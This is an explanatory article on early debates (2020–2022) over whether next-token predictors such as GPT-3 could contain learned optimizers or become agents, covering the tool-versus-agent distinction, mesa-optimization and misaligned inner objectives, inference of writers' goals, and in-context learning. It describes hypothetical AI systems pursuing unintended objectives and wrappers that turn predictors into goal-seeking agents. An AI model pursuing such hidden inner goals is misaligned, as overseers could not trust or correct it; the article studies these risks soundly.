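# Early arguments that next-token predictors could contain or become agents (2020–2022)

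## Next-token prediction and the question of tools and agents

A next-token predictor is a computer model that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Large language models begin as next-token predictors. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a predictor ten times larger than almost any earlier language model, and its fluency set off a dispute about what such a model is. Many people took it as a sign that a very capable artificial intelligence could be a text predictor with no goals, and so easier to control than a machine that pursues its own. Others answered that prediction could still lead to goals, because the predictor might model goal-directed people in detail, training might produce an optimizer inside it that nobody designed, the characters in its text might behave as real agents, or users might build agents out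 of it. Much of the argument between 2020 and the end of 2022 depended on how predictors learn and on what words such as "agent" mean.

### How a predictor learns, and how people use it

Training starts from a fixed body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web text, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. A program splits the text into tokens and feeds them to the model in sequences of up to 2,048. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. One such run of the network, from input text to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

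The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and charges a penalty, the log loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (in natural logarithms), a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and full certainty in the right token costs nothing. Over a stretch of tokens x₁ to xₙ the penalties add up:

L = − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

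The program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, would alter this sum, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of about 3.2 million. Brown and colleagues list as one of the method's limitations that every token counts equally in the sum, regardless of its importance. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

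After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, and the model runs one forward pass, which gives probabilities for the next token only. Ordinary software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this process produces sentences and essays.

During training, a language model never receives its own outputs as input, whereas in use the text it receives after the prompt is mostly its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) treats these as two distinct modes and uses the field's name for the training mode, teacher forcing. Suppose the training text reads "The keys were on the table." After "The keys were on the", the model gives "floor" a probability of 0.4 and "table" 0.2. The penalty, based on the probability given to "table", is 1.6,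 and the next input is still "The keys were on the table". When a user runs the finished model on the same opening, the software may well draw "floor", which then becomes part of the input for every later pass.

During training, a base model cannot lower its loss by steering a text towards something easier to predict, because its predictions do not change the text that follows. When the model is used to generate text, however, its outputs shape its later inputs. Anyone who argues that a predictor would learn to steer has to explain how training would teach it to, and those who think it could not still have to account for this feedback, which was absent from training. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the training score depends on what the model does or writes.

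Engineers knew about the mismatch long before GPT-3 and saw it as a problem of quality. A model that makes a mistake in use has to continue from it, so errors can cascade, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio and colleagues (2015) proposed to remove the mismatch by randomly replacing some true tokens with the model's own during training, more often as training went on. This method is poorly suited to large language models for two reasons given in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). Splicing a model's guesses into real text often makes the text ungrammatical or false, and the method is hard to fit to the parallel training that transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) rely on.

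### Tools and agents

The terms "tool" and "agent" came from an earlier debate. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012) wrote that the institute seemed to assume that any general AI would act to maximize some measure of utility, but he thought most existing software showed another possibility.

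Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the software would lead it to trick the driver into accepting. Karnofsky summarized the difference between a tool and an agent as two lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize parameter P, given an existing set of data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, including the alternatives and likely consequences, while an agent carries out A. He considered it a category error to describe the tool as "wanting" anything, and he thought a general AI in tool mode could be extremely useful and much safer than one in agent mode.

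For the purposes of the later debate, a tool AI can be defined as a system that computes and displays answers and leaves people to act on them, and an agent as a system that selects actions for their expected effect on some goal.

Critics attacked the distinction between tools and agents by pointing to how tools would work internally and how people would use them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had already argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought ordinary software was evidence against it. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, commenters replied that people can use tools to build agents. One described a "tool" that only showed its user an invitation to press Enter for peace. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern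 Branwen added an economic argument that users would come to prefer agents anyway.

GPT-3 looked even more like a tool than Google Maps did. Its training data were fixed, its weights did not change in use, and its output was text that had no effect until a person acted on it. Google Maps ranks routes by how well they serve a driver, whereas GPT-3's training loss measured only how well its probabilities matched existing text. Yet GPT-3 seemed useful despite having no apparent goal, because it could take on many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In July 2020 the philosophy blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, in which David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent" and seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text.

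In the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues write that useful language systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as only making predictions, and they name reinforcement learning as one way forward.

Karnofsky's argument also fit GPT-3 imperfectly. His case for safety depended on programmers being able to separate the step that calculates from the step that acts, and he said he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides this way. Nobody wrote GPT-3's calculating step. Training set the model's weights, and Brown and colleagues concede that its decisions are hard to interpret. An observer could therefore be sure that GPT-3 only output probabilities without knowing what sort of computation had produced them.

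### Learned optimizers and inner objectives

A year before GPT-3, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied terms for the possibility that a trained network might itself be an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights for ones with a low loss. If the network it finds also runs a search of its own, the network is a learned optimizer, which the paper names a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). The inner objective is the one that the network's own search uses. Programmers choose the training loss but not the inner objective,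 because training keeps whatever worked on the training data.

They illustrate this with a maze in which developers reward a system for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to doors will score the same as one that searches for routes to red things. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second network may navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

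The same paper draws a comparison with evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and, in humans, produced brains that search for ways to get what people want. A person who decides not to have children may satisfy their own desires while doing badly by evolution's standard. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as an evocative analogy.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. An optimizer also need not be an agent. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, searches through routes and scores them, which makes it an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition and a tool by his. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about optimizers whose objectives extend to the real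 world. They describe the learned optimizer as the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and warn against picturing a small agent inside it. Their examples come largely from reinforcement learning, but they hold that learned optimization might in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. They describe the conditions for it as very poorly understood, and the paper does not show that text prediction meets them.

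### Represents, contains, or is part of

People who argued about GPT-3 and its successors often conflated three claims: that a predictor represents agents, that it contains an agent, and that a system built from it is an agent.

In the Daily Nous collection, Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of how GPT-3 represents speakers with different views. If a prompt introduces a speaker called Sarah who likes science, GPT-3 continues as Sarah and praises science. If the prompt introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it continues as Bob and criticizes science. From text written by many people, the model has learned how people with certain views tend to talk. A biography also represents a person with aims, without having those aims itself.

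The maze example can be turned into text to show how a predictor could contain an optimizer. Suppose a predictor learns from written records of maze walks that all end at a red door. If it has learned only which turns tend to follow which, it contains no optimizer. But if, within a forward pass, it searches through possible routes, scores them by whether they end at something red, and gives a high probability to the first step of the best one, it is a learned optimizer with an inner objective. In a maze with a blue door, it may then predict that the walker will head for a red curtain. This hypothetical example uses "contain" in the loose sense that Hubinger and colleagues allow, since the whole network does the searching.

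The third claim concerns the software that people attach to the model. A short program, called a wrapper, could give a predictor the log of an assistant tidying an inbox, carry out each command that the model writes, add the result to the log and run the model again. The wrapper and the predictor together may select actions for their effect on a goal, even if the predictor alone only outputs probabilities. Chalmers had this possibility in mind when he suggested that GPT-3 might be an engine "under the hood" of many agents, and that perhaps those larger systems should be assessed for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) similarly distinguish the language model, which in their analysis falls short of agency, from the extensions that turn it into an agent-like system.

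Each claim can be true without the others. GPT-3 could write Sarah's lines from stored patterns, without any internal search or a wrapper. A predictor trained only on solved number puzzles, with no author or character in the text, might still learn to search for solutions. It would then contain an optimizer without representing anyone. A wrapper can also supply all the goal-directedness. For example, it could list ten possible emails to a customer, use a predictor to estimate how probable the words "I'll take it" are after each, and send the email with the highest probability. This system closely matches Karnofsky's description of an agent, and it would still be an agent, though a clumsy one, if its predictor were a crude table of word frequencies.

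These claims therefore require different evidence. Prompts like Askell's can show that a model tracks a speaker's views, but they can't show whether it searches for anything, because the 2019 definition of search concerns the model's internal workings. Proof that the network contains no optimizer would not show that the email program is safe.

### Main texts, 2019–2022

- June 2019: Hubinger and colleagues define learned optimizers and their objectives.
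- May 2020: Brown and colleagues present GPT-3.
- May 2020: Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argues that "'just' a text prediction model" may be a big part of general AI.
- July 2020: Zimmermann and colleagues collect philosophers' first reactions to GPT-3.
- August 2020: Abram Demski, in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*, takes up whether learning from a prompt counts as learned optimization.
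- September 2020: John Maxwell, in *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize & how we might change this*, argues that next-token training could favour looking ahead.
- November 2021: Xie and colleagues publish *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.
- April 2022: the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagines a predictor whose answer is a program that acts.
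- September 2022: the pseudonymous writer janus, in *Simulators*, separates the model from the characters it simulates.
- December 2022: Jacob Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predictors infer the beliefs and goals of a text's writer.
- December 2022: von Oswald and colleagues publish *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*.

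## Why predicting text may require modelling the writer's goals

People usually write to achieve something. A customer writes to a shop to get money back, and a campaigner writes a leaflet to win votes. These aims affect which words they choose, so a predictor that can work out a writer's aim from the first half of a text should guess the second half better. Training adjusts the network to reduce log loss, and better guesses reduce it, so training should favour networks that infer what writers want, even though nobody labels the training text with these aims.

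### The formula behind the argument

Probability theory gives the argument an exact form. The probability of the next token is a sum over all the authors who might have written the text:

p(next token | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next token | a, text)

Here "a" is a kind of author with certain beliefs and aims, not necessarily a named person. The term p(a | text) is the probability that such an author wrote the text so far, and p(next token | a, text) is the probability that this author would write a given token next.

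Suppose a predictor is partway through an email about a broken kettle, and the author wants either money back or something else, such as a spare part. The next word is "refund" with probability 0.30 if the author wants money back and 0.01 if not. A predictor that ignores goals and treats both kinds of author as equally likely gives "refund" a probability of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.155. If "refund" then appears, the loss is 2.69 bits. (Bits come from taking the logarithm to base 2, so that a probability of one half costs one bit.)

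Now suppose the writer mentioned earlier in the email that this was the second kettle to fail, and that people who want their money back are 19 times as likely to write this as people who don't. Bayes' rule then changes the even odds to 19 to 1, or a 95 percent probability that the writer wants their money back. The probability of "refund" rises to 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.2855, and the loss falls to 1.81 bits.

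The average saving is smaller than 0.88 bits, because "refund" usually does not come next. When another word appears, the more confident predictor has given it less probability. If we count only whether the word is "refund", that predictor's loss is then 0.48 bits, against 0.24 for the predictor that ignores goals. If the 95 percent confidence is justified, the average saving at this position is about 0.08 bits.

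The formula is an identity, so it holds for the true probabilities however a predictor arrives at them. An ideal predictor must behave as if it had weighed the possible authors, but a real network might do this either by representing their aims or by storing associations between words. For example, it could raise the probability of "refund" because the word often followed talk of a second failure in its training data, without representing a person who wants anything.

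### The last fractions of a bit

Stored associations improve prediction only up to a point, which is one reason to expect a model to learn something more. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern follows a model through training and measures its progress in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to around 5, learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it to below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Gwern puts human performance on the same task at about 0.7 bits and asks what a model must learn to close the remaining gap.

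He answers that the remaining errors are rare and have a tiny effect on average, but are hard to remove. A model that writes "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things" has made a mistake any reader would notice, but it is off by only one letter. A model that always gets such pronouns right improves on one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character on average. A story in which someone is alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The effect in the kettle example is similarly small, since a reduction of 0.08 bits over an 800-character email is about 0.0001 bits per character.

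Gwern's example of what lies in the last stretch is a scene in which a dozen people scheme against one another over dinner. The scene is new, so a model cannot have memorized it, and a model without a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) will waste bits on every line. He concludes that the last bits are the most valuable, since they require most of what people mean by intelligence. Besides modelling people's aims, he also lists causal reasoning, logic and knowledge of ordinary facts, such as that ice cream put in a freezer does not melt.

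Gwern also explains why he had long found this kind of argument unconvincing. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but nothing guarantees that training will reach such a loss. Reaching it might take more text than exists, or the model might keep learning surface facts and never learn to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered these doubts, because its loss kept falling with size as forecast and new abilities appeared as it fell. However, he knew of nobody who had predicted when those abilities would appear, and he could not say which ones would follow from a further drop. The falling loss is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned to model people's goals. An average over billions of tokens cannot show whether a reduction of a ten-thousandth of a bit came from better guesses about what people want or from a larger stock of facts.

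### Predicting a player who plans

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that anything would push GPT-3 to plan, since its training never rewards a prediction for what happens later. Another commenter agreed about the training but replied that the data could push it to plan, because people plan when they write. As a more obvious example, this commenter suggested a GPT-like system that learned to predict the moves of a chess program that uses tree search. In that case, the goal is known and the planning is explicit.

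A chess program that plans ahead tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those. It scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. Suppose it gives up its queen to win five moves later. Players rarely give up a queen, so a predictor that relies on general habits will assign the move a very low probability and receive a large penalty. A predictor that works through the same lines of play will assign it a much higher probability. The penalty covers only the current move, but that move depends on the program's calculations about later ones. Training on enough such games should therefore push the predictor towards reproducing the planning, or towards some shortcut that gives the same answers.

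As with the kettle, a predictor might use a shortcut. An experienced chess player can often recognize a winning sacrifice from the pattern of pieces without calculating, and a network might learn to do the same. (Whether real networks look ahead is a separate question, on which there is now experimental evidence.) Ordinary writing also puts much looser demands on a predictor than chess does, because a chess program pursues one fixed goal by one method, while a blogger may have several aims and may change them halfway through a post.

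### Text without its context

John Maxwell's essay of September 2020 suggested that a predictor might gain from looking several words ahead. In the comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty, arguing that even the best possible forecast of language, like that of the weather, soon becomes useless. One reason is that people write to tell readers something they could not have worked out from the opening. Another is that the model's only input is the text, which leaves the writer and intended audience unknown. Even a model that could predict what any given person would say next could not determine which person had written the text. Within a few words, its continuation would almost certainly diverge from the author's.

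Maxwell asked whether OpenAI had removed authors' names and titles from the training text. To nostalgebraist this made no difference, because a byline is only more text and can be false. As an example, nostalgebraist's comment included the title of Maxwell's own essay with Maxwell's name under it. Even an accurate byline can be ambiguous. "Julius Caesar" might mean the Roman general or someone using his name on a forum, and in a novel the relevant author could be the novelist or the character who is speaking. Maxwell replied that his name in the byline still made it far more likely that he was the author. If people can judge whether he wrote a passage or nostalgebraist wrote it to make a point about bylines, he saw no reason why a language model could not in principle do the same.

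Maxwell's reply is the better one as far as the author-inference argument goes. In the formula, a byline is evidence that raises p(a | text) for some authors, but not to 1, and the kettle example works without a byline. In fact, nostalgebraist described language modelling as guessing what the author will do next, which is close to the argument's claim.

The objection is stronger against predicting exact wording far ahead. A predictor that gives each correct token a probability of one half gives the correct ten-token continuation a probability of about one in a thousand. A writer's aim usually lasts longer than ten tokens. The customer with the broken kettle will probably still want a refund ten words later, whatever those words are, so the aim can still help a predictor that can't predict the exact wording.

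Later models can also infer more about an author than the 2020 exchange might suggest. Gwern's website keeps a *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* of studies and anecdotes about models that identify or profile people from their writing. In the title of one listed article, Piper (2026) reports that an AI needed only 150 words to identify her. A model can name a writer only if it has had access to their work or a description of them, and identifying a writer is different from knowing what they want from the text. Still, these reports are evidence against the idea that text without context reveals almost nothing about its author.

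A model may also have inferred more about an author than its output shows. *Truesight*, a post on LessWrong, argues that guesses about the author help with next-token prediction, and that later training may stop a model from expressing them. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, Gwern (2025) proposes getting around this with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler properties. Both propose research and do not report results.

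### Andreas's case that language models model agents

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, December 2022) gave the argument its fullest academic statement. It claims that current language models, when predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, or of agents mentioned in it. It also claims that these representations affect what the models write, much as a person's intentions affect what they write.

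In Andreas's account, a person with beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be forms an intention to communicate something, then writes. The training data contain only the writing, and a language model learns a smoothed version of its distribution. Suppose the sampling software has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then randomly draws the word "sentient". To continue plausibly, the model now needs to predict what else a person with this odd belief would think, although few people in the training data hold it. The earlier text did not imply such an author, but once the random draw has introduced one, the later text has to fit.

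Andreas tested the idea with simulated authors of three types. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. He generated 10,000 documents, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small recurrent network to predict the text without author labels. Of the documents sampled from the trained network, 31 percent fitted a type A author, 33 percent fitted type B, and the rest fitted only type O. A linear classifier, which computes weighted sums of the network's internal values, could identify the author type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A documents, it produced type A statements 89 percent of the time.

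This shows that next-token training can produce a representation of the author, and that the representation can control the output. The world was built to make this easy, however, since the author's type was the only thing that tied a document together. For real text Andreas turns to three earlier studies:

- **Intentions.** Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The value of a single unit in it predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.
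- **Beliefs.** Li and colleagues (2021) used models that had read text adventures and laboratory instructions. From the models' internal states they could read off facts such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97 percent accuracy. After they edited a beaker's representation to "empty", the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.
- **Desires.** Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent.

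The evidence gets weaker as the states get closer to goals. In the review and beaker studies, researchers changed the network's internal state and the output changed, which directly supports Andreas's second claim. But a positive attitude to a pair of trousers is a very simple intention, and the model could be tracking the beaker's state as a fact about the story without attributing it to anyone. The truthfulness study comes closest to a goal, but the researchers changed only the prompt. The professor prompt may have worked by making the model infer a desire to be accurate, or by making the text resemble a kind of document in which accurate answers are common.

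Andreas writes that the experiments show narrow slices of beliefs, desires and intentions, useful for particular tasks, and no general-purpose representation of them. The experiments all use English. Even with Professor Smith in the prompt, 42 percent of the answers were wrong. Some of the training text comes from automated processes with no intention behind it. The models also run a fixed number of steps for each token, and he notes that a network of fixed depth cannot in general imitate standard planning methods, which often search through many branches and may need any amount of computation. This also limits the chess argument, because training may reward reproducing a long search that the network cannot carry out in one forward pass.

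### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like p(a | text) inside a network. It assumes that hidden variables corresponding to human-interpretable concepts generate the text. Under assumptions the paper calls mild, a next-token predictor's internal representations then approximate a linear transformation of the probabilities of those variables given the text. If a writer's aim is one of the hidden variables, a linear classifier like the one Andreas used should be able to detect it. The theorem does not establish that aims are among the variables a given model has learned.

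The most direct recent experiment concerns what chat models infer about the user. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights answer multiple-choice questions about the user in thousands of conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes, from education to whether the user was seeking the truth. The researchers then trained a small add-on that compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers and wrote those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. Training adjusted the add-on until the copy gave the same answers as the original.

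Holmov and colleagues could change what a model inferred about its user by changing the 128 numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model, these edits flipped 78 percent of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13 percent for random edits of the same size. Changing the user's inferred intent also changed whether the models refused a harmful request, even when its wording stayed the same. An inference about someone's aim therefore affected the models' behaviour, as Andreas's second claim requires. However, the edits were imprecise, and in Llama they also flipped 37 percent of the answers about other attributes. All three models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so the results do not show how much of this comes from next-token prediction alone.

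Holmov and colleagues also trained classifiers on prompts that directly stated a fact about the user. These classifiers scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attribute. Classifiers trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Models therefore seem to represent stated attributes differently from inferred ones. This is a reason for caution about the Professor Smith result, because that prompt explicitly described the author's desire to be truthful.

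Holmov and colleagues measured what a model infers about its user, which may be wrong. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested the accuracy of inferences about goals in a world of toy blocks. A robot had information about only some of a person's goals, such as having block 5 on block 1, while the person's plan also served others, such as holding block 2. Language models were given the plan and had to name all of the person's goals without adding false ones, and their success varied. Inferring goals from a list of actions also differs from inferring them from prose, where writers often hint at what they want or say it openly.

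### Representing a goal and having one

Even if future work shows that predictors represent writers' aims accurately and in detail, it would not follow that a predictor has aims of its own. The network in Andreas's miniature encyclopedia experiment could write as a type A or a type B author, depending on its internal state, and it did not keep to either view from one document to the next. "The LM is not an A-type agent," he writes, although it is easy to make it act like one. For the same reason, he sees no sense in expecting a model as a whole to hold beliefs when it was trained on writers who disagree. He allows that a model has beliefs and goals while it simulates goal-directed behaviour, in the sense that a robot's planning software has them.

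A chess predictor can model a player's goal without having that goal itself. To predict a game between two searching programs, it has to model White's aim of winning on White's moves and Black's conflicting aim on Black's. If it favoured White by giving too much probability to mistakes by Black, its prediction loss would rise. When the players are weak, the predictor with the lowest loss will give high probability to blunders that nobody trying to win would choose. To have the goal of winning, the predictor would have to select its outputs because they lead to a win, even when the player it was predicting was about to lose.

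## The 2020 dispute over in-context learning as learned optimization

GPT-3 often gave more correct answers when its prompt included worked examples, although its weights stayed fixed. This is called in-context learning, and readers disagreed about what it showed. Some saw only good prediction. Others concluded that training had produced a second learning process inside the network, and they counted this as evidence that a text predictor could contain a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019.

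### What GPT-3 did with examples

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives no examples, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's input, usually 10 to 100. In one task, the researchers put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word, and GPT-3 had to recover the word. An example in the prompt might read "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession". The prompt ended with a new scrambled word and an equals sign, and GPT-3 continued the text.

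These were the largest model's scores in 2020, in percent correct:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted characters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Reading reversed words | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition test problems and found only 17, so memorized sums do not explain the addition scores.

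The quiz scores suggest that examples can help without teaching the model anything about the subject. A worked example about a river does not contain the answer to a question about a film, so the seven-point gain probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Unscrambling words is more likely to involve learning, since the score rose eightfold and the examples show a rule that the model might not have met before. Brown and colleagues left the question open. They thought GPT-3 was more likely to have learned artificial tasks like unscrambling from the prompt, whereas it must have learned to translate during training.

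### Why people called it learning to learn

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern described the few-shot results as meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training, the outer process, had produced an inner process that picks up tasks from a prompt. He suggested that the inner process ran on attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. Attention could act as "fast weights", which change with every prompt while the ordinary weights stay the same.

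Gwern used arithmetic to explain how training could produce in-context learning. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need, so early in training it does well by memorizing. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store, and eventually the general method predicts them better. He thought the same reasoning applied to learning tasks. Web text contains a huge number of small tasks that differ slightly from one document to the next, and a network that cannot learn each of them separately does better with a general way of learning a task from the text it is given. He guessed that GPT-2 had been too small or too briefly trained to get that far. This explanation is plausible, but Gwern had not looked inside the network to check it.

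He also connected GPT-3 with a result from reinforcement learning. Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind had trained a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next, on bandit problems. In these problems, a player chooses repeatedly between options, such as slot machines, without knowing which pays best. Each training episode was a new problem with new odds. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network more problems. It still tried the options, found the better one and then mostly stayed with it. Since its weights could not change, it had to be storing what it learned about the current odds in the hidden state.

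Botvinick said that this outcome was unavoidable in any system that has a memory, shapes that memory through reinforcement learning, and trains on a series of related tasks. "You can't stop it," he said. GPT-3 clearly meets only the last condition. OpenAI had not trained it with reinforcement learning, and it has no hidden state that passes from one token to the next. Botvinick's result therefore made inner learning in GPT-3 more plausible, but his claim that it is unavoidable did not cover GPT-3.

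One commenter on LessWrong used the example of a player choosing between two slot machines to explain why training would build a learner inside a system that was already learning. The player only needs to remember how often it has tried each machine and how often each has paid. A recurrent network can keep these tallies in its hidden state and update them after every try, while the outer training process would have to record them through small changes to the weights, which is slow and awkward. Gwern argued more generally that an inner learner can specialize. OpenAI's robot-hand system, Dactyl, trained a recurrent network on many simulated hands, and the network then adapted to a new hand while using it. Gwern estimated that this was several orders of magnitude faster than retraining, though the same network would be useless for playing a video game.

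### Search and control

The LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* started an argument about whether the bandit result was an example of learned optimization. Nevan Wichers objected that the network might be following a very simple rule. For example, 90 percent of the time it could pick the option that had given the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Such a rule adapts to each new problem without going through possible actions and scoring them.

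Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Karnofsky had criticized under its earlier name), took up this objection in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* in August 2020. He used a distinction from his earlier essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process compares candidates against an objective and picks one, which is the kind of search that the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer requires. A control process reacts to its inputs at each moment in a way that moves things towards a goal, and it cannot try an action and then take it back. His examples of control are thermostats, organisms and missile guidance systems. He considered both ideas meaningful and did not want to reserve the word "optimization" for either.

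On the scrambled words, a predictor that searches would generate several possible answers inside the network, score each by how well it fits the examples, and give a high probability to the start of the best one. A predictor that works by control would produce an answer directly from the examples and the new word, without comparing alternatives. Either kind of predictor could improve from 8 to 67 percent, so in-context learning is evidence for control at most and does not show that GPT-3 met the 2019 definition.

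Demski thought searchers were probably more dangerous, because a system that searches over plans can use a model of the world, including a model of its own training. But he did not think controllers were safe. The bandit network seemed to have learned a reinforcement learning algorithm, which, unlike a thermostat, can adapt to new situations and behave in clever new ways. Botvinick's group had also suggested that the inner algorithm might be model-based, meaning that it predicts the results of actions before choosing one, which would make it much closer to search.

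The distinction between searchers and controllers also affects which safety measures could work. Demski suggested that a strong preference for fast computation might eliminate searchers, since a network that has memorized a search's answers is faster than one that runs the search. Controllers might survive this. He had cited a counterexample by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, as a case of control, but she pointed out that its circuit simulates an agent that searches, and so searches too. Demski accepted the correction. The exchange shows that the two are hard to tell apart even in a circuit described on paper, and there was no such description of GPT-3.

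### Whether a network without memory can learn

Demski noticed that people readily discussed inner optimizers in the bandit network but had only speculated about them in GPT-3. He dismissed one reason, that text prediction sounds harmless, as irrelevant. He took more seriously a second reason, that GPT-3 has no recurrence. After it produces a token, the next forward pass receives only the text. Software often saves intermediate results, but the network could recompute them from the same text. GPT-3 therefore seemed to have nowhere to store what an inner learner would need to retain.

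Demski answered that GPT-3 could reconstruct what it had learned from the prompt at every step, and that if this worked, the missing memory hardly mattered. Gwern agreed, arguing that a hidden state is a condensed version of what a network has seen, so a large enough transformer with access to the whole text can compute anything the hidden state could contain. GPT-3 could not learn from examples if it saw only one token at a time, but the same is true of a recurrent network without its hidden state.

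Kosoy replied that this was true for agents with unlimited computing power and false for real ones. Her counterexample was a game built on a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. (Multiplying two large prime numbers is a familiar example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.) The game has three steps:

1. Player A secretly writes down x, a string of n bits.
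2. Player B announces a string y.
3. Player B announces a string z.

B announces y and then z, and A writes down a string of bits, x, before seeing z. If y = f(z), A's score is the fraction of positions at which x and z have the same bit. Otherwise, A scores 1. B wants A's score to be as low as possible, so B should choose z at random and announce f(z) as y. If z were predictable, A could copy it and score 1. A's best strategy is to write down random bits, which gives an average score of one half.

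A recurrent network can play B's part by keeping z in its hidden state while it outputs y. After a transformer outputs y, its history contains only y. To output a matching z, the transformer would have to reverse f, which is infeasible. Gwern asked why the transformer could not store z in its activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Kosoy answered that at this point it has no activations except those it can compute from y.

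By then Kosoy had found a way around her own example. If someone mixes random bits into the transformer's input, those bits remain in the text. The transformer can use them to choose z, output y, and then recompute z from the same bits. This lets a transformer simulate any recurrent network that makes random choices. When Gwern kept arguing, she told him she had already conceded the point.

The game does show that GPT-3 cannot choose a secret at random and keep it for later. The only random choices during generation are the tokens that the software draws, and these are visible in the text. But learning from a prompt requires no secrets, because the examples remain in the text.

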